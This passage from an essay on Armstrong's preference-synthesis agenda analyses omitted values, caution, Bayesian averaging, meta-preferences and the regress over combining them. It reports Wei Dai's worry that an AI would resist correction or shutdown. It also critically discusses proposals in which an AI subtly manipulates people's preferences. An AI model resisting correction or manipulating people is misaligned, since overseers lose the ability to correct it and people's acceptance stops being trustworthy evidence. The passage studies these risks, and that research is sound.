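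In the comments on Armstrong's proposal, Wei Dai asked how the AI would discover a mistake that the designers were certain about. Suppose they assign zero value to some kind of computation that is actually terrible. If they leave no room for doubt, the AI will give the alternative a probability of zero and never revise it. Armstrong replied that this part of the post was aspirational and underdeveloped. The problem is serious for preference synthesis because an omitted value is in exactly this position. To avoid it, the designers would have to leave some doubt about everything, including things they have never considered.

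Armstrong's later work on concept extrapolation is partly an attempt to let an AI add variables as it learns more. In his interview with AXRP, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". At first it has no need to distinguish the expression from the word. Once it can edit the words, it can change the word without changing the expression, and it should then generate several candidate goals. Similarly, an AI that has only seen comfortable people with friends may treat company and comfort as one thing until it considers a plan that separates them. The plan to isolate the person could thus reveal the missing variable, as long as the AI checks for this before it acts.

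### Caution in unfamiliar situations

Small errors in a utility function do little harm if they stay small everywhere. If the synthesised function never differs from the true one by more than ε, maximising it loses at most 2ε, because the chosen world can be worse than it looks by ε and the best world can be better than it looks by ε. An omitted value can break this guarantee. If the function counts comfort but omits friendship, for example, the error may be small in ordinary life, where comfortable people usually have friends, but enormous in the worlds an optimiser would create. A world's unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning sign even when nobody knows which value is missing.

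*By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, a preparatory post for Armstrong's agenda, sets out the rule behind the agenda's slight penalty for extreme situations. The penalty applies automatically when the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. His main example is a race created to be willing slaves. Freeing them against their will would be pointless, and it isn't clear whether anyone should change what they want, but it seems better not to create them at all and to use robots without consciousness instead. Similarly, being safe from hurt normally suggests a kind family and trustworthy friends. In the lonely life it means having nobody around, so the rule could penalise that life even though company isn't on the list. It might miss milder versions, since many people already live alone and the associations would seem intact.

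The person may not share this preference for caution, so Armstrong classes the rule as a global meta-preference and admits that it partly overrides the person. He limits this by letting the person's other preferences outweigh the penalty. For example, he says some future changes to the human condition would worry him at first, but he has strong meta-preferences for accepting them if they seem fine on reflection. He acknowledges that the rule favours the status quo, but thinks this is justified while people are still defining their values, and that they can take more risks later, when they act on those values.

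The penalty's mildness is also a weakness, because a strong optimiser searches for plans whose gains outweigh the penalty. But a much larger penalty could block futures in which the person develops new values.

A commenter on the post argued that caution needs no special rule because it follows from properly accounting for uncertainty. An AI may choose a possible future because it greatly overestimates that future's value, whereas underestimating one only makes it miss an opportunity. Suppose 100 unfamiliar futures are all worth 0, and the AI's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking future will then appear to be worth about 2.5. The AI should correct for this by lowering its estimates, most of all the least reliable ones. Armstrong said he would consider the argument, and when someone asked him again four years later, he said he believed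 he agreed.

An AI can also be cautious in how it acts, not only in how it scores possible futures. Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI systems will inevitably meet situations unlike those they learned from, and that no reward function can be right for all of them in advance. He wants systems to detect unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, for example by asking for help. He notes that researchers have studied this kind of detection widely for tasks such as image classification, but less for AI agents that act in the world, where the risks are greatest. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* suggests that extreme solutions to a badly specified goal resemble overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in a strange way that fails elsewhere, and that similar remedies may help with both. For omitted values, asking for help has a clear advantage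 over a penalty because the answer can add the missing value to the list.

### Does uncertainty solve the problem?

Abram Demski responded to Armstrong's proposal in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asks why a weighted average of nearly right functions would be safe if a single nearly right function becomes dangerous under strong optimisation, since the average is itself only nearly right. Averaging gives the AI some reason to avoid plans that one candidate function rates as terrible, but enough moderate gains on the other candidates can outweigh that reason.

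Demski argues that even if the true function is among the candidates, it is guaranteed to have influence only if its weight is above one half. Suppose it has a weight of 0.4 and six wrong candidates have 0.1 each, with all scores between 0 and 1. A plan that scores 1 on all six wrong candidates and 0 on the true function gets a weighted total of 0.6. A plan with the opposite scores gets only 0.4, so the AI picks the first plan and ignores the true function, even though it is by far the most probable candidate. Demski adds that the real situation should be better, because plausible candidates must all fit the same evidence about the person and so will agree on a lot. But they may also share the same omission.

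Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half holds only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If people suffer steep losses whenever some key variable disappears, and the designers include this fact, the AI will avoid such losses. He made the same point elsewhere with a robot that chooses between two squares and assigns a 50.1% probability to a reward for standing on the left square and 49.9% to one for standing on the right. With constant rewards, the robot stays on the left forever, but if each further turn on a square is worth even slightly less than the last, it keeps visiting both.

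Demski mentions an alternative with a similar effect, which is to raise each candidate's score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If any score is zero, the product is zero, so it is never worth sacrificing one candidate completely. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of weight × ln(score), so the method is equivalent to the earlier division of resources.

Demski also objects that the standard guarantees for this kind of reasoning assume that one of the candidates is correct. Armstrong agreed that he needs this assumption, but said his method satisfies it because he defines the right function as whatever his procedure constructs, provided the set of possible functions is large enough for the designers to be confident they haven't missed anything. That condition is hard to meet because the proposal's main danger is that the designers miss something. *AISC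 team report*, by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, raises practical doubts. Initial probabilities are notoriously hard to specify, computers may be unable to calculate the ideal ones exactly, and the actions that look best usually lie far from the cases designers have data about.

Armstrong's other reply, which is more relevant to meta-preferences, is that many of them are conditional, so designers don't need to foresee every problem. They only need to define something that will recognise a problem when it arises. A commenter made a similar suggestion about the candidates. The person's true preferences needn't be among them, as long as every plan the person would veto scores very badly under at least one of them. This requires much less than a complete list of values. For instance, the lonely life would score badly under a candidate that valued only long conversations, even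 though that candidate misses most of what company means to people. If the AI simply averages the candidates, however, high scores from the others can still outweigh this low one. To prevent that, the AI would have to stop and ask whenever a plan scored very badly under one plausible candidate. Demski notes that at some point further questions are no longer worth asking, and the AI has to act despite any remaining doubt.

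Demski doubts that unlimited optimisation becomes safe just because the AI represents its uncertainty. He is drawn to quantilisation, in which the AI picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly ordinary plans instead of taking the best plan it can find. The more certain the designers are of the function, the smaller that percentage can be. Quantilisation gives omitted values some protection without naming them, because ordinary plans mostly leave people's friendships alone, but it also gives up most of what a powerful AI could achieve.

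Wei Dai worried that such caution could waste an astronomical amount of resources over the whole future, because if the uncertainty never goes away, the AI will keep spending resources on values that people might have but don't. Armstrong accepted this loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially since he thinks human values have diminishing returns. The logarithmic example supports him. Wasting half of all resources lowers the person's total by about 0.69, however much there was to begin with, whereas leaving out friendship lowered it by about 2.1. If value instead grew in proportion to resources, wasting half of them would lose half of the achievable value.

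Wei Dai's other concern was that the AI might resist correction. As people worked out what they valued, their goals would move away from the AI's uncertain mixture, and the AI would then have a reason to stop them from changing the mixture or shutting it down. Designers would therefore need an AI that accepts human correction, and he suspected that most of the safety would come from that acceptance.

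## Meta-preferences that conflict, refer to themselves or remove values

Meta-preferences can restore or protect values, but they can also lower their weights, and some common ones lower many weights at once. People who think about ethics often want their morality to be simple, consistent or elegant, and the easiest way to simplify a set of values is to drop some of them.

### How a wish for simplicity removes values

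Armstrong recognised this danger early on in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, where he complains that people have tried to resolve human values too elegantly. Some produced complete theories that ignore most of what people value, such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Others analysed a tiny part of the problem thoroughly, as in the many papers on whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. He suggests defining philosophers as people with unusually strong meta-preferences for consistency, simplicity and logic. Giving such preferences more weight in a synthesis makes the result more coherent but increases the risk of losing key parts of human values.

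Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's wish to keep their grandfather's grave tended has a weight of 0.2. They also have the meta-preference "I want a simple moral system", with a weight of 0.5. Its endorsement of the wish is −0.6, because the wish doesn't follow from any of their general principles. Armstrong's 2019 version applies meta-preferences first, so the wish's weight becomes 0.2 + (0.5 × −0.6) = −0.1. The method replaces this negative result with zero, which removes the wish from the function.

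Now add a meta-preference that Armstrong sets against the wish for simplicity, "value is fragile and needs to be preserved". If it has a weight of 0.4 and endorses the wish about the grave at 0.5, it adds 0.2:

0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1

The grave gets back half its original weight. The 2018 rule, which averages over orders, gives 0.1 without the opposing meta-preference and about 0.17 with it.

Subtraction takes the largest share from minor values. A value with a weight of 0.9 that faced the same disapproval would keep 0.6, or two thirds. A meta-preference can also act on many values at once, so it can remove more total weight than it has itself. If the person has 20 small attachments with weights of 0.1 each, the wish for simplicity, with a weight of 0.5, can remove them all, for a total of 2. A synthesis that loses them all might still meet Armstrong's standard of adequacy, because none of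 them is a strong value and the combined loss may not be a disaster.

Designers could instead make disapproval reduce a weight by a percentage. A 30% cut would leave the grave with a weight of 0.14, and only a 100% cut would remove it. But if approval also worked by percentages, it could never restore a forgotten value, because any percentage of a zero weight is zero. It would probably be better for approval to add to a weight and disapproval to reduce it by a percentage, although someone who really wanted to get rid of a value would then find it hard to do so.

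Machine learning researchers use regularisers, which are penalties that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely. They choose a regulariser's strength by trying several settings and checking each against known answers. Designers cannot choose the strength of the wish for simplicity this way. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong points out that there are no known answers to check a person's synthesised values against, and he therefore recommends a very weak regulariser. This seems right, for the same reason that he keeps even very weak preferences.

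### People who don't want a compromise

Some people would reject even a tiny exception to a simple theory. Armstrong has the impression that certain total utilitarians strongly prefer 100% total utilitarianism to 99.99% total utilitarianism with 0.01% of something else. They are persuaded by arguments that no other theory avoids a series of counterintuitive problems, though Armstrong doubts that these are problems.

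The last 0.01% could matter a lot. If the resources of a billion galaxies are available in the future, 0.01% is 100,000 galaxies, far more than anyone would need to tend every grave and garden on Earth.

An ordinary weight can't represent this preference, because it would favour every increase in total utilitarianism's share, whereas these people care about the difference between all and nearly all. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a perfectly simple function earns a bonus of 0.3. Giving other values any weight, whether 0.01% or 50%, forfeits the whole bonus, so the preference provides no reason to keep their weight small once they have any. Designers should either drop the other values completely or weight them as if the preference didn't exist.

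The 2019 agenda treats "the finished function should be simple" as a global meta-preference, which keeps such demands out of the sum. That leaves the decision to the designers, who may also prefer a simple function.

### When views about values conflict

The wish for a simple moral system and the wish to preserve fragile values are at the same level, since both concern the person's other values. The default method adds their effects, as in the case of the grave. In the 2018 version, each wish could also reduce the other's weight. If both started with a weight of 0.5 and fully opposed each other, both would end at 0.25.

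Adding the two can produce a compromise that the person wouldn't choose. Someone might want simple principles for dealing with strangers and no principles for their family, but the sum would partly simplify both. Adding them also assumes that the two considerations can be measured on a common scale, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes for values in general. A conditional meta-preference, such as "use simple rules, except with my family", avoids both problems if the person holds it. Armstrong allows for this. If someone would always answer the same way when asked about a particular contradiction, that answer can settle it, at least if they hold it strongly and the conflicting preferences are weak.

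When a meta-preference conflicts with a strong ordinary preference, the default method again compares their weights. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to be thin but also wants a piece of cake. Many people have a meta-preference that favours long-term goals, so the synthesis shifts the balance towards being thin, but the person still gets some cake.

The rule that protects the cake also protects addictions. If a craving for cigarettes has a weight of 0.9 and the wish to quit, which counts fully against it, has a weight of 0.5, the craving keeps a weight of 0.4, and the AI still has a reason to supply cigarettes. Under a strict ordering that puts meta-preferences first, the wish to quit would override the craving, but vague wishes would also override strong loves.

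The right weight is hard to choose because wanting to quit can mean several things. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, lists three. The smoker might accept a pill that stopped them smoking. They might feel and talk about quitting in certain ways. Or, if they were training a superhuman AI, they might try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but have no common essence. Someone could refuse the pill and still want to change the code, so how strong their wish to quit appeared would depend on which of these the designers measured. Willingness to change the code is closest to the information preference synthesis needs, but few people have ever faced that choice.

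In a third kind of conflict, the person likes the method but hates its result. In Armstrong's population ethics example, someone accepts each step of an argument but is repelled by the conclusion. Letting that reaction decide would protect values that the argument left out, but it would also protect prejudices, because no argument could correct a strong first reaction. Armstrong doesn't give the starting person a veto, because some of their preferences rest on false beliefs and have to change, and others shift when the method makes vague views consistent. But he does think that a result is wrong from that person's perspective if it strongly contradicts what they would want.

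Someone could want to follow a simple theory unless it led to something they found terrible, just as the people in *conditional meta preferences* would give up a cause that led to disaster. This condition would stop them from following the theory to the repugnant conclusion, but it wouldn't keep the grave tended, since nobody would call an untended grave a disaster.

Some conditional preferences create new risks. A person who wants to believe any long theory that sounds convincing in effect removes the limit that one-step hypotheticals were meant to place on long arguments. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person could meet its condition. He adds that the wish to believe convincing theories might cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing. That seems optimistic, since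 an AI that chooses which theories to present could present only one.

### Preferences that refer to themselves

"I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference. If simple preferences deserve extra weight, so does this one, which strengthens the case for simplicity. "I want complexity in my values" is also a simple preference, so by its own standard it deserves less weight.

A commenter on *Resolving human values* suggested a way to calculate the effect. Each value appears at every level and may endorse or oppose only the values one level below. The designers then see what happens to the weights as they add more and more levels. For a preference with a weight of 1 that endorses itself with strength k, each new level gives:

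new weight = 1 + k × previous weight

If k is 0.5, the weight goes from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, and it approaches 2. If k is −0.5, it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and approaches about 0.67. So mild self-reference causes no trouble. But if k is 1, the weight grows forever, and if k is −1, it alternates between 1 and 0. The commenter had noticed that the weights might alternate and thought this could be a useful way to handle contradictions, or at least to show the designers that one exists. When k is −1, a weight of 0.5 would be consistent, because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but a calculation that starts at 1 never reaches it.

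Armstrong's 2018 rule sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero, so this preference would keep its weight of 1. The rule guarantees an answer by ignoring part of what the person said. In his later agenda, Armstrong suggests that logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to statements of logic, could deal with outright contradictions. He was more worried about self-reference that arises in everyday life.

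A wish to improve oneself can be self-reinforcing. In the interview, Armstrong imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each version extends its compassion further and wants the next to go further still. Eventually he values insects, then rocks, as much as humans, and finally he removes humans because they can damage mountains. The first version would be horrified by this outcome, even though each version approved of the next.

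Armstrong therefore distrusts reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by refining their preferences until they agree with their meta-preferences. Someone with no preferences is already in equilibrium, and so are many people with very simple ones. If very different people ended up with similar values after enough refinement, he would take this as a sign that the process had removed most of what made them different. Steiner illustrates the same risk by comparing the process to water flowing downhill. If the water collects in a nearby lake, the person has changed a little and perhaps become more consistent, but if it reaches the ocean, where many different people would end up, little of the original person remains.

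Armstrong's remedy ties each change to the starting point, so the original person's idea of compassion still counts. This also protects omitted values, since the original person may object to losing something that their fifth successor no longer remembers. But the remedy requires a way to measure how far someone has moved. Steiner notes that real changes can be sudden jumps. A listener suggested that a distant state might count as close if a person could reach it in one jump. Steiner was reluctant to accept this, because the problem was how to measure distance in the first place.

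Another preference in *Resolving human values* refers to the synthesis itself. Suppose the AI predicts that someone's future weight for a value will be either 0 or 80, with equal probability, and settles on 40. In either case, the AI's weight will differ from the person's by 40 points. The person could reasonably prefer that the AI agree with them. But the AI could also satisfy this preference by changing the person's weight to 40. Armstrong recognises that the preference would give the AI a motive to manipulate people, and that people might find this dubious.

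### "You're not the boss of me!"

Other people want to disagree with the AI. Armstrong named this problem in 2018, and by 2019 it was one of the two gaps that worried him most, along with the wish to keep growing morally. He expects people generally to reject or want to change any set of values a machine assigns to them, largely because a machine assigned it. He told the Future of Life Institute that this was "a perfectly fine meta-preference" but that he had no way to capture it in his system. He compared it to a Gödel statement, a sentence that refers to the system containing it in a way the system can't handle.

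No change to the weights can satisfy such a person, because they would reject the new function too. Armstrong suggests that they may object to how they received the values, not to the values themselves. If so, changing the process could help. He therefore proposes that the person help refine the AI's first version, an idea he credits to Tim Genewein.

Armstrong defended his other suggestion, subtle manipulation towards a function that the designers trust, by pointing out that human preferences are inconsistent. People who are told what their true preferences are will probably insist that their real ones are subtly different. The commenter who objected took him to mean that manipulation would compensate for rebellious impulses that made the function unstable. The commenter thought people free to change the function might learn over time that being capricious with their AI didn't serve them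 well, whereas discovering the manipulation could make them rebel more.

The commenter has the better argument, though learning from experience works only if people can undo their mistakes. A capricious change could do permanent damage if a powerful AI acted on it immediately. A waiting period between the change and any irreversible action would prevent much of this damage without manipulation.

Manipulation would also make people's acceptance of a function almost useless as evidence that the function is sound. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that people left alone accept 60% of sound functions and 20% of defective ones. Acceptance then triples the odds that a function is sound. If manipulation raises these figures to 95% and 90%, acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Designers need this evidence unless they are already certain that nothing is missing, and Armstrong's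 own worry about omissions is a reason not to be certain.

The suggestion is surprising because Armstrong had spent years trying to prevent manipulation of this kind. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examined agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to influence what they learn, and it described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. The 2019 agenda also tries to remove any incentive for the questioner to influence a person's answers. It relies on the person's other preferences to prevent the AI from forcibly rewriting them, but subtle manipulation could have the same result without force.

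Manipulation would also be hard to limit. In *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), Armstrong considers an AI so persuasive that a pleasant ten-minute conversation with it could also be brainwashing. People generally object to brainwashing but see nothing wrong with a pleasant conversation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers several ideas for getting an AI to talk to people without trying to manipulate their desires, and guesses that none has a precise definition that would help with the technical problem. If that is right, designers who permitted a little manipulation might have no reliable way to tell the AI where to stop.

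### Telling defiance from a missing value

In the example of the lonely life, the person may reject the function because it leaves out company or because a machine produced it. An observer could not tell which from the refusal alone. Armstrong expects people to be more likely to refuse once they have explored the result and found its counterintuitive parts, some of which may well be omissions.

*Resolving human values* gives a partial test for whether a person's disagreement with a function matters. If the person will disagree equally with any function, Armstrong says, the designers may as well ignore the disagreement. If the disagreement varies from one function to another, the AI can try to reduce it, weighing that reduction against the person's other values.

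This could dismiss a real report of a missing value. If every function the AI shows the person leaves out companionship, the person may object equally to all of them. Constant disagreement can therefore mean either defiance or a shared omission, and the designers need to vary something else to tell which.

One option is to vary who wrote the function. Suppose the person rates how strongly they object to four descriptions of a future life, from 0 to 10. The AI wrote two of them and the person wrote the other two in earlier sessions. With invented ratings, the results might look like this:

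| Author | Company missing | Company included |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 9 | 5 |
| The person | 5 | 1 |

Here a description's rating rises by 4 points if the AI wrote it and by 4 points if it leaves out company, and neither effect depends on the other. The person is both defiant and right about the omission. If they were only defiant, they would rate both of the AI's descriptions 5 and both of their own 1. If all four descriptions left out company and the person rated them all 5, authorship would make no difference, and the designers should look for something missing from all four.

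The comparison has practical problems. People may recognise their own drafts and defend them out of pride. Designers could include drafts by friends or omit the author's name, but lying about the author would be another form of manipulation. A single set of ratings would also be weak evidence, since people's answers vary with wording and mood.

The designers could also let the person edit the function and then check whether they stand by their changes. Suppose the person adds a weekly dinner with their brother. If they still want the dinner after the AI has adopted the change, the function was probably missing something. If they want to remove it as soon as the AI agrees, they are more likely to be objecting to the AI's role. Further edits aren't in themselves a sign of defiance, because someone who restores one missing value may later remember another. Reversals are stronger evidence of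 defiance, though people do sometimes change their minds.

Even pure defiance can reveal an omitted value, because someone may care about deciding for themselves how to live. Adding company to the function wouldn't satisfy that wish if the AI still decided everything else. The person would also need the power to change the function later, including in ways the AI considered a mistake.

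## The regress: who decides how the deciding preferences are combined

Someone with the power to change their own function will have opinions about how to change it, and those opinions can conflict. The same problem arises in the synthesis, before anyone changes their function. The synthesis uses meta-preferences to decide how to combine ordinary preferences, but the meta-preferences also need to be combined. A person can have preferences about how to do that, and those preferences then need a rule for combining them.

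For example, someone might want the synthesis to give more weight to their settled convictions, which would give friendship a weight of 0.3. They might also want it to give more weight to their strongest feelings, which would give friendship only 0.1, because their friendships are steady and undramatic. Suppose the first wish has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Averaging the two results with those weights gives friendship 0.22, while following only the stronger wish gives it 0.3. The person may have a view about which method to use, such as a dislike of compromises. If they also dislike letting a narrow majority settle something important, their views about the method conflict, and another rule is needed to combine them.

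A person could also have an opinion about the order of the steps. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, that order determined how much the wish for simplicity counted.

### Does a higher-order desire have special authority?

Philosophers met a similar regress in the debate about free will. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argues that people differ from other animals because they care which of their desires move them to act. He imagines two drug addicts who want the drug and also want to refrain. One wants the second desire to win, so when he gives in, he acts against what he really wants. The other doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and doesn't count him as a person in the full sense.

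Frankfurt saw that people can have desires about their desires, then desires about those, and so on. He thought that little except common sense and tiredness keeps them from continuing. But he also thought that a person could stop without being arbitrary, by committing decisively to one desire. He wrote that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no separate question arises at each of them.

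Gary Watson (1975) replied in *Free Agency* that higher-order desires are still desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire, and being about other desires doesn't explain why it should decide the outcome. His own solution separates what people value from what they merely want. He observed that when people deliberate, they usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on.

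Watson's objection only partly applies to preference synthesis, because Armstrong doesn't let a preference win just because it is higher-order. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, a paper Armstrong co-wrote, likewise hold that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. But the objection still applies to the order of the calculation. In Armstrong's 2019 version, a wish about one's attachments can lower the weight of a love, but even a strong love can't lower the weight of the wish. The 2018 rule is easier to defend here, because it lets any statement on the list support or oppose any other, whatever its level.

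It can also be hard to say what level a preference is on. Armstrong (2020), in *Preference synthesis illustrated*, worked through his own opinions of the *Star Wars* films and then asked whether the meta-preferences he had found were genuine. One had been more subconscious, and another looked more like a standard preference. The level determines what a preference can do. "I like stories that hang together" adds one more thing to want if it is an ordinary preference, but as a meta-preference it could lower the weight of the person's fondness for every scene that doesn't fit.

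Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared a commitment to a finished calculation. A person who has added up some figures could check the total forever, but can reasonably stop once they are confident that another check would give the same answer. Designers could similarly stop at a level if they had good reason to think that higher levels would not change the result. But the levels can agree even if a value was left out at the start, just as a person who left out a column of figures can get the same total on every check and be equally confident in it.

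### Idealised preferences rest on meta-preferences

Designers might try to avoid the regress by asking what the person would want under ideal conditions, rather than what they now think about the method. Many fields define a person's real interests this way. The usual conditions are rational reflection, full information, no pressure and plenty of time.

Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. If someone wants others to judge their interests by what they would think when calm and well informed, they have a view about which of their states of mind to trust, and not everyone shares it. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

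Two cases show how hard it is to choose the ideal conditions for reflection neutrally. A man trapped under a boulder will die unless he cuts off his hand. He can't bring himself to do it, but he would want to if he could reflect calmly. Another man is about to buy a grand piano with money that could save several lives, and he would donate the money instead if he pictured those lives more vividly. Many people will agree about what both men should do, but no general definition of ideal conditions requires calming the first man and stirring the second man's feelings. People choose those conditions because they already have a view about which decisions are better.

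Even the wish for consistency is optional. Franklin and colleagues note that when people's preferences clash in an unfamiliar case, how they settle the clash often depends on their circumstances, the people around them and the framing of the issue. Yet people also seem to want their ethics to be consistent, which Franklin and colleagues call a third-order preference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone should systematise their values at all. Ethicists often treat their intuitions as imperfect evidence of true principles, and look for those principles as if fitting a curve to data. They differ in how much accuracy they will give up for simplicity and elegance. If there are no true principles to find, as Armstrong assumes for the purposes of his method, only a preference can determine how smooth the curve should be.

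People's meta-preferences differ, and some may be bad. A commenter on *A theory of human values* would worry less about Armstrong's scheme if designers used it on someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. The commenter thought many other people have meta-preferences that seem terrible, or at least different ones that probably lead to different final values. But the commenter added that extracting MacAskill's meta-preferences correctly seemed equivalent to learning from him how philosophy works. Choosing him as the model would also be a decision about method that someone else would have to make. Armstrong avoids that decision by using each person's own meta-preferences, but he then has to decide how to combine them.

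### Stopping at a fixed default

Armstrong ends the regress at the designers' default method. His main reason, which he gave the Future of Life Institute in 2019, is that the procedure has to reach a result. Most people have no strong view about how to weigh a wish for economic growth against a wish to believe only the truth, so the procedure needs a default for cases their meta-preferences don't settle. The default also has to break ties between opposed meta-preferences of similar strength and stop preferences from reinforcing themselves in a loop.

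Some default is unavoidable, because a program needs a rule for interpreting and applying any objection to a method. If someone says "never add my preferences together", the program still has to work out how strongly they mean it, which preferences it covers and what to do instead. Letting the person choose the method has the same problem, since it requires a rule for what counts as their choice when they give different answers on different days.

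Armstrong builds into the default only the distinctions he considers crucial, such as the one between preferences about the world and preferences about one's own identity. He would rather err on the side of separating those two even if the person doesn't. He leaves other distinctions, such as the one between moral and non-moral preferences, to the person's own meta-preferences. Many arbitrary choices remain, and even if none leads to disaster, they can double the weight of a forgotten friendship, as the change from the 2018 version to the 2019 version did.

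The ten mutually supporting values showed why Armstrong wants a method without feedback before he gives meta-preferences more control. His other condition is that the method always reaches an answer, and a small case with invented numbers shows why he needs it. Suppose a person has two wishes about method, and each wish rates two ways of combining ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Method | First wish | Second wish | Sum | Lowest |
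|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Use the lowest rating | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

If the designers start by adding the ratings, "use the lowest rating" wins by 12 to 9. If they switch to the lowest rating, "add the ratings" wins by 4 to 3. A program that kept using the winning method to pick the next one would alternate between them forever. With a fixed default, it would stop after the first step, but the person could reasonably complain that the other default would have given the opposite answer.

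*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* objects instead that more levels make the result less trustworthy. The scheme relies repeatedly on separate judgements, each made without reference to the others, rather than having the AI build an explicit model of the person that would keep their answers consistent. The post argues that this would work if people were reliable about the principles for combining preferences, but they aren't. If this is right, a default that limits the influence of meta-preferences protects the person from their own bad ideas about method. The designers' ideas about the default could be just as bad, though they can test it on many cases before using it.

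### Stopping where opinions run out

The regress might end if people have no views past a certain level. In an online discussion of inconsistent preferences, one reader asked why an AI couldn't keep appealing to higher-order preferences. If someone's opinion depends on which philosopher they meet first, the AI could show them this and ask again. It could also simulate their reactions to every possible order of meetings, although five philosophers could be met in 120 different orders. The reader admitted that this relied on simulation and was far from a general solution.

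Another participant doubted that most people have higher-order preferences beyond two levels. This didn't match the first reader's own experience, but a third participant thought it fitted how people react when, for example, their worry about global warming conflicts with their dislike of nuclear power. If they can't ignore the conflict or explain it away, they often decide far more by feeling and social pressure than by any principle for resolving conflicts. But you can also keep asking people "why?" for dozens of steps, and the answers branch or go round in circles. In that participant's experience, the answers almost never reach a reason that needs no further reason, apart from the will to live.

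A chain of reasons can be long even if a person has very few articulated views about how to combine their preferences. But a missing view still matters in preference synthesis, because a default is used in its place. The choice between a sum and a minimum affects how much someone gets of what they want, even if they have no opinion about it.

If people do have views at every level, designers could still stop early if each level changed the result less than the one below. As an illustration, suppose that the first level of meta-preferences shifts friendship's weight by at most 0.2, and that each further level shifts it by at most half as much as the last. If the designers stop after two levels, the remaining shifts add up to at most:

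0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1

If friendship has a weight of 0.3 at that point, continuing forever would leave it between 0.2 and 0.4. Stopping after four levels would reduce the possible error to 0.025. The guarantee is less useful for minor values. An error of 0.1 could remove a wish to keep a grandfather's grave tended if its correct weight is 0.08, or include it if its correct weight is zero.

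Nothing guarantees that the shifts will shrink. A meta-preference's level is the number of steps between it and ordinary preferences, which doesn't determine how much it changes them. "Only count principles I would defend in public" could be on the third level and undo most of the second level's changes. Even shifts that do shrink can add up to a large total. If the limits on them were 0.2, 0.1, 0.067, 0.05 and so on, with the first limit divided by the number of the level, the possible total shift would pass 1 at the 83rd level and keep growing. People don't have that many levels of opinions about their values, but the example shows that a few small corrections in a row don't prove that the remaining ones are negligible.

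### Methods that approve of themselves

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* handles the regress with a self-reference. Under its definition, people's wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the method for working out what people would want is supposed to be one they would want. But the AI can't identify that method without first working out what people would want, which already requires a method.

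Mathematicians call the solution to such a problem a fixed point, an input that a process returns unchanged. Here the input is a method of extrapolation, which the AI uses to predict which method people would choose. The method is a fixed point if the AI predicts they would choose that same method. In Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers would write an initial method, which people's extrapolated wishes could then replace. The process still needs a default, but the default can be temporary.

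There may be no fixed point, as with the person with two wishes about method, where each method gives the other the higher score. There may also be several. If the two rows of ratings were swapped, "add the ratings" would get 9 and 3, and "use the lowest rating" would get 5 and 4. Adding would then favor "add the ratings" by 12 to 9, while taking the lowest would favor "use the lowest rating" by 4 to 3. Because each method would select itself, that test couldn't settle which one to use, and the result would depend on where the designers start.

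Philip Trammell (2021) studied a related regress in *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty*. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct may turn to a theory about how to act under that uncertainty, then be unsure which of those theories is correct, and so on. Trammell proved that in some circumstances the successive levels converge on a definite value for every option. The result requires the person to treat these values as quantities on a scale, not just as a ranking, and to accept some further conditions, which are too weak to single out any particular decision theory.

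A simplified case, again with invented figures, shows how the levels can converge even if the person never settles a disagreement about how to combine results. The 2018 and 2019 versions gave the forgotten friendship weights of 0.15 and 0.3. Suppose the person has two opposed views about how to combine these. One gives 60% of the influence to the first result and 40% to the second, and the other reverses the shares. They produce weights of 0.21 and 0.24. If the person is just as divided about how to combine those, the next level gives 0.222 and 0.228, and the one after that gives 0.2244 and 0.2256. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size at each level and both figures approach 0.225, so the choice between the two views makes less and less difference.

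Views that allow no compromise prevent this. If one view always selects the lower figure and the other always selects the higher, the results stay at 0.15 and 0.3 at every level. The people who want 100% total utilitarianism would probably hold such views.

Trammell's result may not fully apply to preferences. It concerns someone who is unsure what they ought to do. That question may have a correct answer, and each theory is an attempt to state it. Two wishes about how to combine one's values may not be attempts at a correct answer, so there is less reason to choose a midpoint between them. The calculation also requires views at every level. If people have no opinions beyond the second level, designers would have to invent the rest, and the convergence would partly reflect what they invented.

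### Rules that would choose themselves

Economists have studied self-approval in voting. This is only an analogue, because the conflicting preferences in voting belong to different people, but it shows how much requiring self-approval can rule out.

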